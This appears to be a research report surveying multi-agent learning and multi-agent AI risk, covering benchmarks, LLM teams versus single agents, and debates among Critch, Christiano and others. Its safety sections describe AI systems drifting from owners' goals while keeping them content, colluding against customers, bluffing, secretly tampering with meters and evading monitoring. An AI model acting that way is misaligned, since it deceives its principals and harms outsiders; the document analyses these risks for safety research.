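Jakob Foerster, a researcher in multi-agent reinforcement learning, thinks that learners would benefit from such machinery. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning and the future of AI* (Harris, 2020) summarises a podcast interview in which Foerster argued that an agent should recognise that other agents have their own thought processes, rather than treat them as parts of the environment that it can't control. If all the agents are identical, each already has a fairly accurate model of the others, namely itself.

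Without such a model, an agent might miss the chance to communicate. In the stag hunt, one of the two hunters might start to whistle whenever it intends to go for stag. The other doesn't know what the whistle means and ignores it. If the first hunter assumes the other's behaviour is fixed, it will conclude that whistling is useless and stop, even though both would gain if the other learned the signal. A hunter that expects its partner to learn has a reason to keep whistling for a while. Foerster concluded that agents have to learn and change a language together.

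### Evidence from primates

Leibo's group also points to human evolution. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates became intelligent mainly because they had to deal with each other. The competitive version of this *social intelligence hypothesis* describes an autocurriculum that works through genetic evolution, in which clever individuals manipulate the rest of the group and the others need to become cleverer to keep up.

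An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2007, supports the idea that human intelligence is distinctively social. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well. On social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and both species of ape about a third. The apes may have done worse partly because the experimenters were human. But if the difference is real, people start with an advantage in learning from others, and their advantage in physical reasoning may come later as a result.

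A comparison of more than 140 primate species suggests the opposite. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* that diet predicted brain size better than group size and other measures of social life did. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight, possibly because fruit is harder to find and ripe only at certain times. This is a correlation, and brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, but the social hypothesis had also relied heavily on correlations between brain size and group size.

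Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a mathematical model in *Nature* in 2018 in which a brain takes energy to grow and maintain but also provides skills that bring in energy. They asked which mixture of challenges would produce a brain and body of human size. The best match was 60% ecological challenges, such as finding food alone, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the core of the competitive version, contributed almost nothing.

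These results are evidence against an arms race of manipulation, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that people need others to learn from. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have strongly promoted the growth of the human brain. Someone who learns from a parent how to dig up roots faces an ecological challenge but relies on another person to meet it. The studies are also about how brains evolved over many generations, so they are only indirect evidence about how a machine should learn within one training run.

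### Reward as the only requirement

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton set out the second view in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They propose that an agent which learns to maximise reward in a rich environment will acquire the abilities that people associate with intelligence, because it needs them to get the reward. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. In their view, it doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill.

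Silver and his co-authors treat other agents as part of the environment and see two advantages in this. First, the agent adapts to the others as they are, so it can profit from their mistakes in ways that an agent assuming a perfect or worst-case opponent can't. Second, the task is well defined, because an agent has a single highest achievable reward for a given set of co-players, whereas a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, as the stag hunt does.

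The two views agree on more than their titles suggest. The second doesn't predict that a robot alone in a maze will learn to negotiate, since nothing there rewards negotiation. Its supporters have nothing against self-play either, as Silver himself led the work on AlphaGo. The views differ on two questions:

- Where should a learner's problems come from? Leibo and his co-authors doubt that progress can continue for long without other learners, while Silver and his do not require them.
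- Does a learner need a built-in way of representing other agents? Foerster expects it to help. On the second view, a strong enough learner will form such a representation by itself if it is useful.

Comparisons of learning algorithms bear mainly on the second question.

### A tournament of learning algorithms

The largest early comparison was *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008), from the University of British Columbia. It introduced a testbed called MALT and used it to compare eleven algorithms. Most were designed for games, including minimax-Q, fictitious play and AWESOME, which tries to detect whether its opponent is playing an equilibrium. One exception was plain Q-learning, which does not model the opponent.

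Zawadzki and colleagues had each of 11 algorithms play every other, and a copy of itself, in 600 two-player games of 13 types. This made 72,600 matches (11 × 11 × 600) of 100,000 rounds each, of which only the last 10,000 counted. They rescaled the payoffs in each game to run from 0 to 1.

Q-learning had the highest average score, 0.714. An algorithm called RVσ(t), which gradually shifts probability towards actions that give high rewards, averaged 0.710, which was not significantly lower. Both scored significantly higher than the other nine algorithms, and an algorithm that chose at random scored 0.480. Q-learning was the best or joint best on 10 of the 13 types of game. It also needed less information, using only its own rewards, while RVσ(t) needed the complete payoff table and an equilibrium calculated from it.

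Q-learning even did well by standards that other algorithms were designed to meet. Minimax-Q is designed to secure the minimum payoff a player can guarantee itself, yet it fell below that level in 28.9% of its matches, against 1.8% for Q-learning. Zawadzki and colleagues suspect that it played so cautiously that it never learned some of the payoffs. Q-learning also had the lowest average regret, although two of the other algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to have their regret approach zero in the long run.

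These results surprised Zawadzki and colleagues, but they took the results as a sign that better multi-agent algorithms must be possible, not that such algorithms are pointless. They had mostly used published settings for the algorithms they compared with Q-learning, without searching for the best settings. One of these algorithms used settings from experiments meant to produce smooth curves rather than fast learning. Q-learning, by contrast, has only three settings, all easy to choose.

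The choice of opponents may matter more. None of the algorithms in the tournament could punish its opponent the way tit-for-tat does, by answering defection with defection. The Q-learner had no memory of the previous round, so it couldn't have played tit-for-tat either. The tournament therefore shows that ignoring the opponent works well against opponents that don't retaliate, but it provides little evidence about opponents that do.

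It also contained a hint of how other agents can exploit such a learner. An entrant called "determined" calculated which equilibrium was best for itself and always played its part in that equilibrium, leaving the other side to adapt. This was one of the best strategies against Q-learning. Suppose two firms want to agree on a technical standard, and each prefers its own. If one firm never budges, a Q-learner running the other will learn that giving in earns more than holding out. The Q-learner has chosen the best reply to the behaviour it sees, but it can't take into account that its own readiness to adapt makes the other firm's stubbornness profitable.

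### Teams that learn separately

Team games are a different test because all the agents share the same goal. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used benchmark based on battles in the computer game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. Foerster helped design the benchmark.

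At the time, most new methods for such games estimated the value of the whole team's situation during training, then had the agents act separately. This seems sensible, because an agent that learns by itself can't easily tell whether its own actions or a teammate's won the game, and its teammates keep changing as they learn. In independent PPO, each agent runs the ordinary algorithm and predicts future reward only from what it can observe, with no theoretical solution to either problem.

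In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that independent PPO matched or outperformed the leading joint methods on this benchmark, with little tuning. They suggest that PPO may be robust to some kinds of non-stationarity. One possible reason is that PPO limits how much each update changes an agent's policy, and teammates that change slowly are easier to adapt to.

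*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) extended the result to three more test suites, including a soccer simulator and the card game Hanabi. It also covered multi-agent PPO, in which the part that predicts rewards receives information about the whole team during training, much as in hide-and-seek. PPO-based methods often matched or beat more specialised ones in final results and in how much experience they needed.

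Both studies support the second view on built-in machinery, since neither version of PPO explicitly models what teammates want or think. But the agents trained with the same teammates they later played with, so they could develop shared habits, which often fail with a new partner. The StarCraft agents also did not face an enemy that learned from them. These benchmarks therefore leave out much of what makes other agents difficult to deal with.

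### One language model or a team

More recently, researchers have studied whether several language models working together do better than one. This is a different question from whether intelligence needs other agents to learn from, because the models have finished training and don't learn from each other during the task. But if other agents were valuable in almost any form, we would expect teams to regularly outperform single models.

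There is a theoretical reason to expect them to lose when the total amount of computation is the same. Let C be everything that one agent has read, Y the correct answer, and M a message that the agent writes about C for a colleague. A result from information theory called the data processing inequality says that

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the material the agent wrote it from, and it may well contain less. A single agent that keeps everything in view avoids this loss.

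*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this argument and reports results consistent with it. On questions that require combining several facts, single agents did as well as or better than teams across several families of models when both had the same number of tokens (words or parts of words) to think with. But the inequality is about the information an agent has, and an agent doesn't always use all of it. A model that reads 300 pages may overlook the one sentence that matters. If long or cluttered material makes a model miss things, a team that divides the pages can do better.

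Dividing the work has another drawback, because each member gets only part of the budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes a choice between scaling up a single agent and scaling out to many. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's error rate is proportional to its budget raised to the power −0.3. Ten agents with a tenth of the budget each would then make errors at about twice the rate of a single agent with the whole budget. The team would do better than the single agent only if combining the ten answers more than made up for this higher error rate.

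The broadest comparison comes from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In *independent* teams the members had no contact and a program simply joined their answers together. *Centralised* teams had a coordinator, *decentralised* teams debated among themselves, and *hybrid* teams did both. The percentages in the last column are relative to the single agent's success rate:

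| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Change from worst to best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing real software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

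On average the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results differed greatly between tasks. Financial analysis divides naturally. One agent could look at news about regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, while a coordinator combined what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although a lookup is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up effort that the task needed.

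Kim and colleagues also propose a general rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In their statistical model, the benefit of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to roughly 45%. If the rule holds, teams should become less useful for any given task as models improve. The tests used models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so stronger models may already have passed the threshold on many of these tasks.

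The exact threshold is doubtful, however, because it would move a long way with different values inside the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate, which runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Kim and colleagues also no longer count the −0.236 as a confirmed effect once they account for the relationship between results on the same set of tasks. The office tasks don't fit the rule well either, since debating teams gained 6% there even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Whether a task splits into separate parts explains the pattern in the table at least as well.

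It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say that teams and single agents had the same number of tokens, but they also report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many. Those ratios match the difference in turns, which averaged 7.2 for a single agent and between 11.4 and 44.3 for the teams. If the teams did use more tokens, extra computation may account for part of their gain in finance, and their losses outside finance are even more striking.

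Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model, which limits how much one member could contribute that another couldn't. A smaller test on web search mixed stronger and weaker models, some from different companies. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, largely because of their strongest member. So far, there is little sign that different models working together show abilities that none of them has alone.

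### Learning from the human record

Language models don't fit neatly into either view. In the first and longest phase of training, a model predicts the next token in a collection of text that doesn't change in response to what the model has learned. The resulting models can still explain, negotiate and divide up work, so they seem to have acquired a good deal of social skill without interacting with other agents.

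A supporter of the first view can reply that language models do learn from other agents, through text that people wrote while they argued, taught, traded and tried to outwit each other. If human innovations accumulate through cultural memory, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, then a language model starts out with a large share of that memory. On this reading, learners need other agents to learn from, but those agents don't have to be present.

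The success of language models doesn't clearly confirm the second view either. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, not to obtain reward from an environment. Developers use reinforcement learning afterwards, but by then the model already has most of its knowledge of language and people. Silver and his co-authors claimed that reward would be enough to produce such abilities. Language models show that imitation can produce many of them, which is a different claim but compatible with theirs.

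The problem problem, the difficulty of finding enough new tasks to learn from, returns when a model has learned most of what human text can teach it. In mathematics and programming, a developer can generate new exercises and have a program check the answers without a second agent, so the second view looks strong there. Negotiation is harder to treat this way, because a good offer is one that the other side will accept, and the other side may change its behaviour after seeing how the model bargains. An exercise with a fixed answer can't reproduce this change. Training this skill requires co-players that adapt, whether people or other models.

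The human record covers people dealing with people, and contains little about how AI agents behave towards thousands of copies of themselves, or towards agents that can read and exploit their habits. As the Singapore Consensus noted, developers don't currently train language-model agents for strategic interaction with competitors, so the models learn about it mostly from text about humans.

To test the two views directly, researchers could give two copies of a language model equal amounts of further training. One copy would train with co-players that keep learning, and the other on a fixed set of tasks of similar variety. Researchers would then compare the two on problems that neither had seen, as OpenAI did with its hide-and-seek agents. If the first copy did better only in games with other agents, that would favour the second view. If it also did better at tasks it performed alone, such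 as planning or writing software, that would be much stronger evidence for learning from others than the hide-and-seek experiment could provide.

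## Whether aligning each system is enough for safety: two views

A very capable agent can do damage when it interacts with other agents, whether or not it had others to learn from. Most safety research tries to prevent damage by aligning each system with its principal. Some researchers think this would remove most of the danger. Others think well-aligned systems could still cause disasters together, because their principals want different things.

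### Two aligned agents and one well

Suppose that Ann and Ben are farmers who draw water from the same underground source. Each has an AI agent that decides how heavily to pump this season, without knowing what the other agent will do. Their profits, in thousands of dollars, have the form of a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Ben's agent pumps lightly | Ben's agent pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's agent pumps lightly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
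| **Ann's agent pumps heavily** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents are perfectly aligned, since each wants exactly what its own farmer wants, the highest possible profit. Heavy pumping is equivalent to defecting. It earns 1 or 2 more whatever the other agent does, so both agents pump heavily, and each farmer gets 1 when each could have had 3.

An inspector who examined either agent would find nothing to correct. Making the agents more intelligent wouldn't help, because under these rules each farmer does better by pumping heavily.

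Different rules would help. If a water authority charged more than 2 for heavy pumping, each agent would pump lightly whatever it expected the other to do, so neither would pay the charge. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the police and the courts as examples of institutions that make cooperation worthwhile in this way.

It would also help if each agent gave equal weight to both farmers' profits. Each would then pump lightly whatever the other did, because light pumping would bring the farmers' total profit to 6 rather than 5 if the other agent pumped lightly, and to 5 rather than 2 if it pumped heavily. Two such agents would earn each farmer 3, although neither would be perfectly aligned with its own farmer. But if Ben switched to an agent that served only him, he would get 5 and Ann would get nothing, so both farmers have a reason not to buy an agent that weighs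 their profits equally.

The example shows that perfect alignment of each agent doesn't guarantee a good result for the principals, but not that bad results are common. Real farmers meet again next season, and they can sign a contract. A good agent might advise its farmer to propose one. Much of the dispute is about how often aligned agents would be in situations where they can't rely on repeated dealings or contracts.

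### From one user to many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, provide a vocabulary for these situations. They describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and classify each case by the number of people and the number of systems, with the people first:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or institution** | Single/single: a farmer with one pump controller | Single/multi: a programmer with a team of coding agents |
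| **Several people or institutions** | Multi/single: a town whose residents share one traffic system | Multi/multi: Ann, Ben and their two agents |

A company counts as a single party if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger do not specify when an institution is united enough.

Critch and Krueger say that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had been about single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one system. This is a natural place to start, since even that is hard to get right. But they argue that a powerful system would not stay in a single/single arrangement for long. Outsiders would want a share of control over it. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they hadn't expected to succeed. They would also have a financial reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories would try to build their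 own. Critch and Krueger call this the *multiplicity thesis*.

Even if the thesis is right, people might be able to handle the result by ordinary political means. Critch and Krueger give the example of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As counterexamples, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms made the American stock market fall suddenly, and the First World War, in which generals had weapons such as the machine gun but no tactics suited to them.

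Political remedies are more promising for slow failures than for fast ones. A political response after fourteen years was soon enough for the ozone layer, but the worst of the flash crash was over within an hour. Critch and Krueger don't predict which kind of failure AI will bring, but they argue that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world urgently needs the answers.

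### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how such a failure might end in human extinction. In its main story, several technology firms sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every company adopts it. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction and electricity, until they can build almost anything without outside help. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

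At first people benefit, because goods become very cheap. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, since the test under competition law is harm to consumers. Company boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time the answer is clear, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The machines gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

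Critch then changes the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict regulations lose business until they relax them. A third version takes months rather than years, and begins with automated organisations that earn a digital currency by arranging deals. Critch calls a process like this *robust* because it continues if someone interferes with one participant, and *agent-agnostic* because it hardly matters who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

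In the production web, competition keeps the process going because a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Correcting a single company therefore achieves little. Critch sees two complementary remedies: giving every system a strong preference against harming humanity, and reducing the competitive pressure.

He applies the same idea to war, imagining two countries that build systems to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and raises a false alarm, and everyone dies. Better engineering would make the false alarm less likely, but the alarm is deadly only because each side relies on massive threats to deter the other. Having a person make the final decision doesn't remove the danger, because the person sees the same false alarm.

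These are stories rather than forecasts, and the economic one depends on a long series of failures by owners, regulators and voters. Critch's variations show that the order of events can change without changing the result, but not that each failure is likely.

### Conflict between rational agents

Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), starts from a puzzle that political scientists have studied in human wars. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 10, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and a fight would do 2 worth of damage to each side. Each can expect 5 − 2 = 3 from fighting, so both would be better off splitting the prize equally. The puzzle is why wars still happen when rational opponents should settle.

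Two sides can end up in conflict without either being stupid or malicious. One side may know something the other doesn't, such as its own strength, and have a reason to exaggerate it. Or both may see a good agreement but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Both problems remain when each side hands its decisions to a perfectly aligned AI system. An aligned agent might even bluff more skilfully on its principal's behalf. Clifton's agenda therefore treats preventing conflict between advanced AI systems as a separate research problem.

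A later example of Clifton's, which Rohin Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, shows how an agent can misjudge another even with unlimited data. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Suppose the second player has rejected every offer below $4 in many earlier rounds. It might be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it might be committed to always refusing unfair offers. Both explanations fit all the data. If the first player believes the second is building a reputation, it will expect the second to accept $1 in a final round, when reputation no longer matters. But if the second player is committed, it will reject that offer and both will get nothing.

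### Three ways to fail together

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, offer a broader classification. They distinguish three kinds of failure by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although cooperation would be desirable.
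- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they should compete, as sellers in a market should.

Alignment has a different role in miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that miscoordinate may already be aligned and lack only skill or a shared convention. In a conflict, each agent may be faithfully pursuing its principal's side of a real disagreement. Sellers' agents that collude may be serving their principals very well at the customers' expense.

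Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, which can lead to more than one of these failures:

| Risk factor | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information misjudge or deceive each other |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent, or in who deals with whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful tendencies |
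| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's reactions in a dangerous loop |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss agreements that would help everyone |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers find new openings, for example by using many agents at once |

Ann's and Ben's agents have a commitment problem, while the production web is mostly a case of selection pressure. Emergent agency is a more basic challenge to aligning each system, because what needs aligning may not be any one system. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, about the possibility that very advanced abilities will first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has them alone.

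The classification identifies possible problems but gives little indication of how large they are. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their factors overlap and may be incomplete, and that researchers need new methods to assess how likely and severe the risks are.

### Two sources of the same loss

A group of agents can produce a bad result because the agents have the wrong goals or because they fail to work together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood (2024), separates these two causes. A delegation game has several principals, each with an agent that acts for them. Problems of *control* arise between an agent and its own principal, and problems of *cooperation* arise among the agents. For each kind of problem, the paper measures how similar the parties' preferences are and how competent the parties are at satisfying them.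 It shows, in theory and in experiments, how these four measures affect the principals' welfare.

The example of the farmers' well shows why the distinction is useful. The two aligned agents earned the farmers a combined 2 out of a possible 6. The missing 4 was due entirely to failed cooperation, since each agent did the best it could for its own farmer.

Now suppose that the manufacturer trained both agents to produce the largest harvest, whatever the cost of the water. The agents have the same goal, and they achieve it by pumping heavily. The farmers again earn 1 each and lose 4 together, but this time the cause is misalignment. These agents would refuse a binding agreement to pump lightly, which the aligned agents would accept. Retraining would help only this second pair of farmers. Since profits are the same in both cases, they don't show whether the agents need retraining or a way to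 make binding agreements.

### The case for aligning each system first

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in an exchange with Critch that the production web is mainly a story of misaligned systems. The companies' owners end up with nothing, even though the machines are supposed to work for them. Critch himself writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, tuned for productive business. For Christiano, a system that keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while moving away from what the owner wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

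He asked what an aligned chief executive would do as the crisis approached. It would presumably explain the situation to its board and put as much effort into securing food and oxygen as other companies put into securing electricity. On this view, aligned systems give good advice as well as following orders. They would advise people on when to seek an agreement with rivals, so in the farmers' case, Ann's agent would tell her to call Ben.

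Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. At first the automated executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them, perhaps even after it warns that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes. Every board would prefer all of them to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. This is the farmers' dilemma with the amount of oversight in place of the amount of water. Critch added that antitrust law may make it harder for the boards to agree on a remedy.

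Small imperfections also matter more when there are many systems. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. A few months earlier, he had calculated that to be even 55% sure that a million independent operations will all avoid some disaster, you need to be about 99.99994% sure of each.

Christiano accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but he thought that the pressure in Critch's story was too weak to cause extinction. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is even smaller. The owner's wealth would grow by a factor of

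10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so the share would shrink by about 31%. That is a modest price for keeping people alive during such enormous growth.

Critch agreed that supporting humanity would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about an early period in which people who care only about power gain an advantage and others copy them to keep up. He thought groups with such simple aims might cooperate more easily than whole countries do. Christiano asked for a concrete case and did not find one convincing. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival for free would lose money, so competition would select against this kind of cooperation too.

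### Would capable agents cooperate anyway?

Carl Shulman sided with Christiano and thought that a few governments could stop such a race. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced roughly two fifths of the world's output. These governments already regulate companies for much smaller reasons than extinction, and honest, competent AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the risk. Critch's personal estimates were still at least a 10% chance that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

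Another participant in the exchange described a flash war in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to serve them but are poor at judging this kind of conflict. The systems recommend automatic retaliation and convince the leaders in good faith that it is safe. When a crisis comes, it moves too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems, or that systems powerful enough for the job would be so bad at predicting the danger. The reply was that leaders might see the systems perform excellently in other areas and assume that they would do as well in this one.

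How much alignment helps therefore depends largely on the order in which AI systems gain abilities. Alignment solves a large part of the problem if they become good at bargaining and foreseeing conflict before people trust them with important decisions, but it may not if they become impressive at everything else first.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that people could ask the first aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. The systems would also have a reason to change themselves. In the farmers' case, Ann's agent could adopt the rule "pump lightly if the other agent verifiably follows this same rule, and heavily otherwise". Ann would still get 1 against an agent that always pumps heavily and 5 against one that always pumps lightly. Against an agent with the same rule, she would get 3 instead of 1. She would do no worse in any of these cases, so even a small chance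 of meeting an agent with the same rule makes the change worthwhile.

The difficulty is verifying that an agent follows the rule. An agent that only claimed to follow it could collect 5 while Ann got nothing. Cleverer agents may get better at checking such claims, but also at faking them. Kosoy said these questions needed more research, although she found it plausible that solving alignment would largely solve cooperation too.

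It is also logical to put alignment first, because a bargain between agents helps the people they act for only if the agents represent those people's interests. If Ben's agent secretly pursues the largest harvest, it may sign an agreement with Ann's agent and then tamper with the water meter. Shulman thought that a reckless party might gain an advantage by releasing systems without doing the work of aligning them, and one such system could undermine agreements among the rest.

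But a misaligned agent need not spoil every bargain. People make contracts with strangers whose motives they don't trust, because meters, deposits and penalties limit what a dishonest party can gain. Similar arrangements could restrain a misaligned agent, as long as it can't evade the monitoring and has something to lose. So research on agreements can be useful even when alignment is imperfect.

Shah thought the production web requires failures of both alignment and coordination, so a large improvement in either would make it implausible. He guessed that one more technical researcher would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but that the person's own interests mattered more than the difference. Critch didn't want existing alignment researchers to change subjects either, but he objected that almost everyone who worried about extinction from AI was working only on alignment.

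### The problem and the technique

Someone who believes that interactions between AI systems are dangerous might conclude that researchers should do more multi-agent reinforcement learning. Critch did not. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten existing fields out of 10 for how much they help to prevent extinction, and for how neglected they were or would become. He called the scores entirely subjective. Half of the fields are shown here:

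| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (working out what a person wants) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

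Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast, interacting machines, which could endanger people. He saw the most promise in work on cooperation between agents that different parties train separately for a competitive task. He gave the field a higher score, 6, for what it could teach people who think about extinction risks.

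Interpretability ties for the highest helpfulness score even though Critch classed it as work on one person and one system, so the scores don't simply favour research on groups. Computational social choice and accountability score well because they deal with several people who must share or govern AI systems, though neither field has to involve agents that learn from each other.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning could therefore be popular while the safety problem remains neglected, and Critch's forecast of 0 for 2030 describes such a future. Shah also doubted that the technique was clearly the best way to make AI systems cooperate. He suggested that training a large language model on text and then using human judgments to make it more cooperative might work better.

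### Could the research do harm?

Research on cooperation might also make things worse. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use skill at cooperating to exclude others, and that some of the abilities involved are close to those needed for coercion. If Ann's and Ben's agents learn to make binding agreements, they can use them to save the well, but also to keep a third farmer, Cara, away from it. An agent that can make a believable promise can usually make a believable threat too. The useful skills may be hard to teach without the harmful ones, since an agent that learns to understand its partners also learns something about how to exploit them.

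In Critch's version of this worry, humans are in Cara's position. Machines that cooperate faster and better with each other than with humans might gradually leave humans out. Something similar happens in the production web, where the companies' skill at making deals with each other is part of the problem.

One reply is that waiting also has risks, because somebody will establish ways for AI agents to deal with each other anyway, and early choices are hard to reverse. Engineers published IPv6, the successor to the internet's main addressing system, in the 1990s, but a large share of traffic still used the old system 25 years later, because each network gains little by switching before the others. If AI agents settle on a protocol that can't verify whom an agent represents, or on a habit of rewarding threats, later researchers may know how to do better but be unable to change it.

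This reply supports early work on identity, on records that outsiders can inspect, and on rules that protect people who aren't party to a deal. It gives much less support to work that simply makes agents better negotiators, which companies will probably pay for anyway. Lock-in can also preserve researchers' mistakes, so a premature standard might be worse than none, especially if people can't revise it.

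Critch and Krueger discuss possible harmful side effects as well as benefits for each of their 29 research directions. For research on cooperation, an obvious test is to include someone outside the deal, like Cara, and report what happens to her as well as the joint score of the agents that made the deal.

### Four questions for judging a setting

The arguments above leave open whether multi-agent safety as a whole deserves more attention than alignment, but they suggest how to compare particular settings, such as bargaining or driving among strangers. The four questions below are original to this report.

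**Does the failure persist among competent agents?** Two agents may crash into each other because both are bad at predicting movement, a problem that ordinary technical progress will probably fix. The farmers' agents fail however clever they are, unless someone changes the rules or gives them a way to make agreements. An experiment can test whether a failure persists by using stronger agents while keeping their goals and the rules the same. If the failure shrinks steadily as the agents improve, it is a weaker reason for a separate field of research.

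**Does the loss persist among aligned agents?** The agents that pursued the largest harvest needed retraining, which is alignment research, while those that pursued their own farmers' profit needed an agreement. Christiano and Critch disagreed about the production web largely because they answered this question differently. Researchers can test it experimentally by giving each agent exactly its principal's payoffs and checking whether the loss remains.

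**Does it occur in deployment?** The flash crash happened in a real market, whereas the production web is a thought experiment. A failure that nobody has observed may still deserve study if it would be severe and hard to reverse, but the case for studying it then depends on whether the model or laboratory game resembles the real world. For example, a game in which agents can't talk is weak evidence about agents that exchange thousands of messages a minute.

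Companies have a reason to repair a team of agents that they sell to a single customer, but much less reason to prevent harm that arises between their agents and another company's. That harm may also affect people who bought nothing from either company. Public research can supply a missing technique and also make it easier for governments to require companies to use it. Critch argues that governments find it hard to demand something that companies can call technically impossible. Companies may be able to use that excuse when a solution is ten years of research away, but it is much harder to use once researchers have published a method.

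## Coordination with unfamiliar partners

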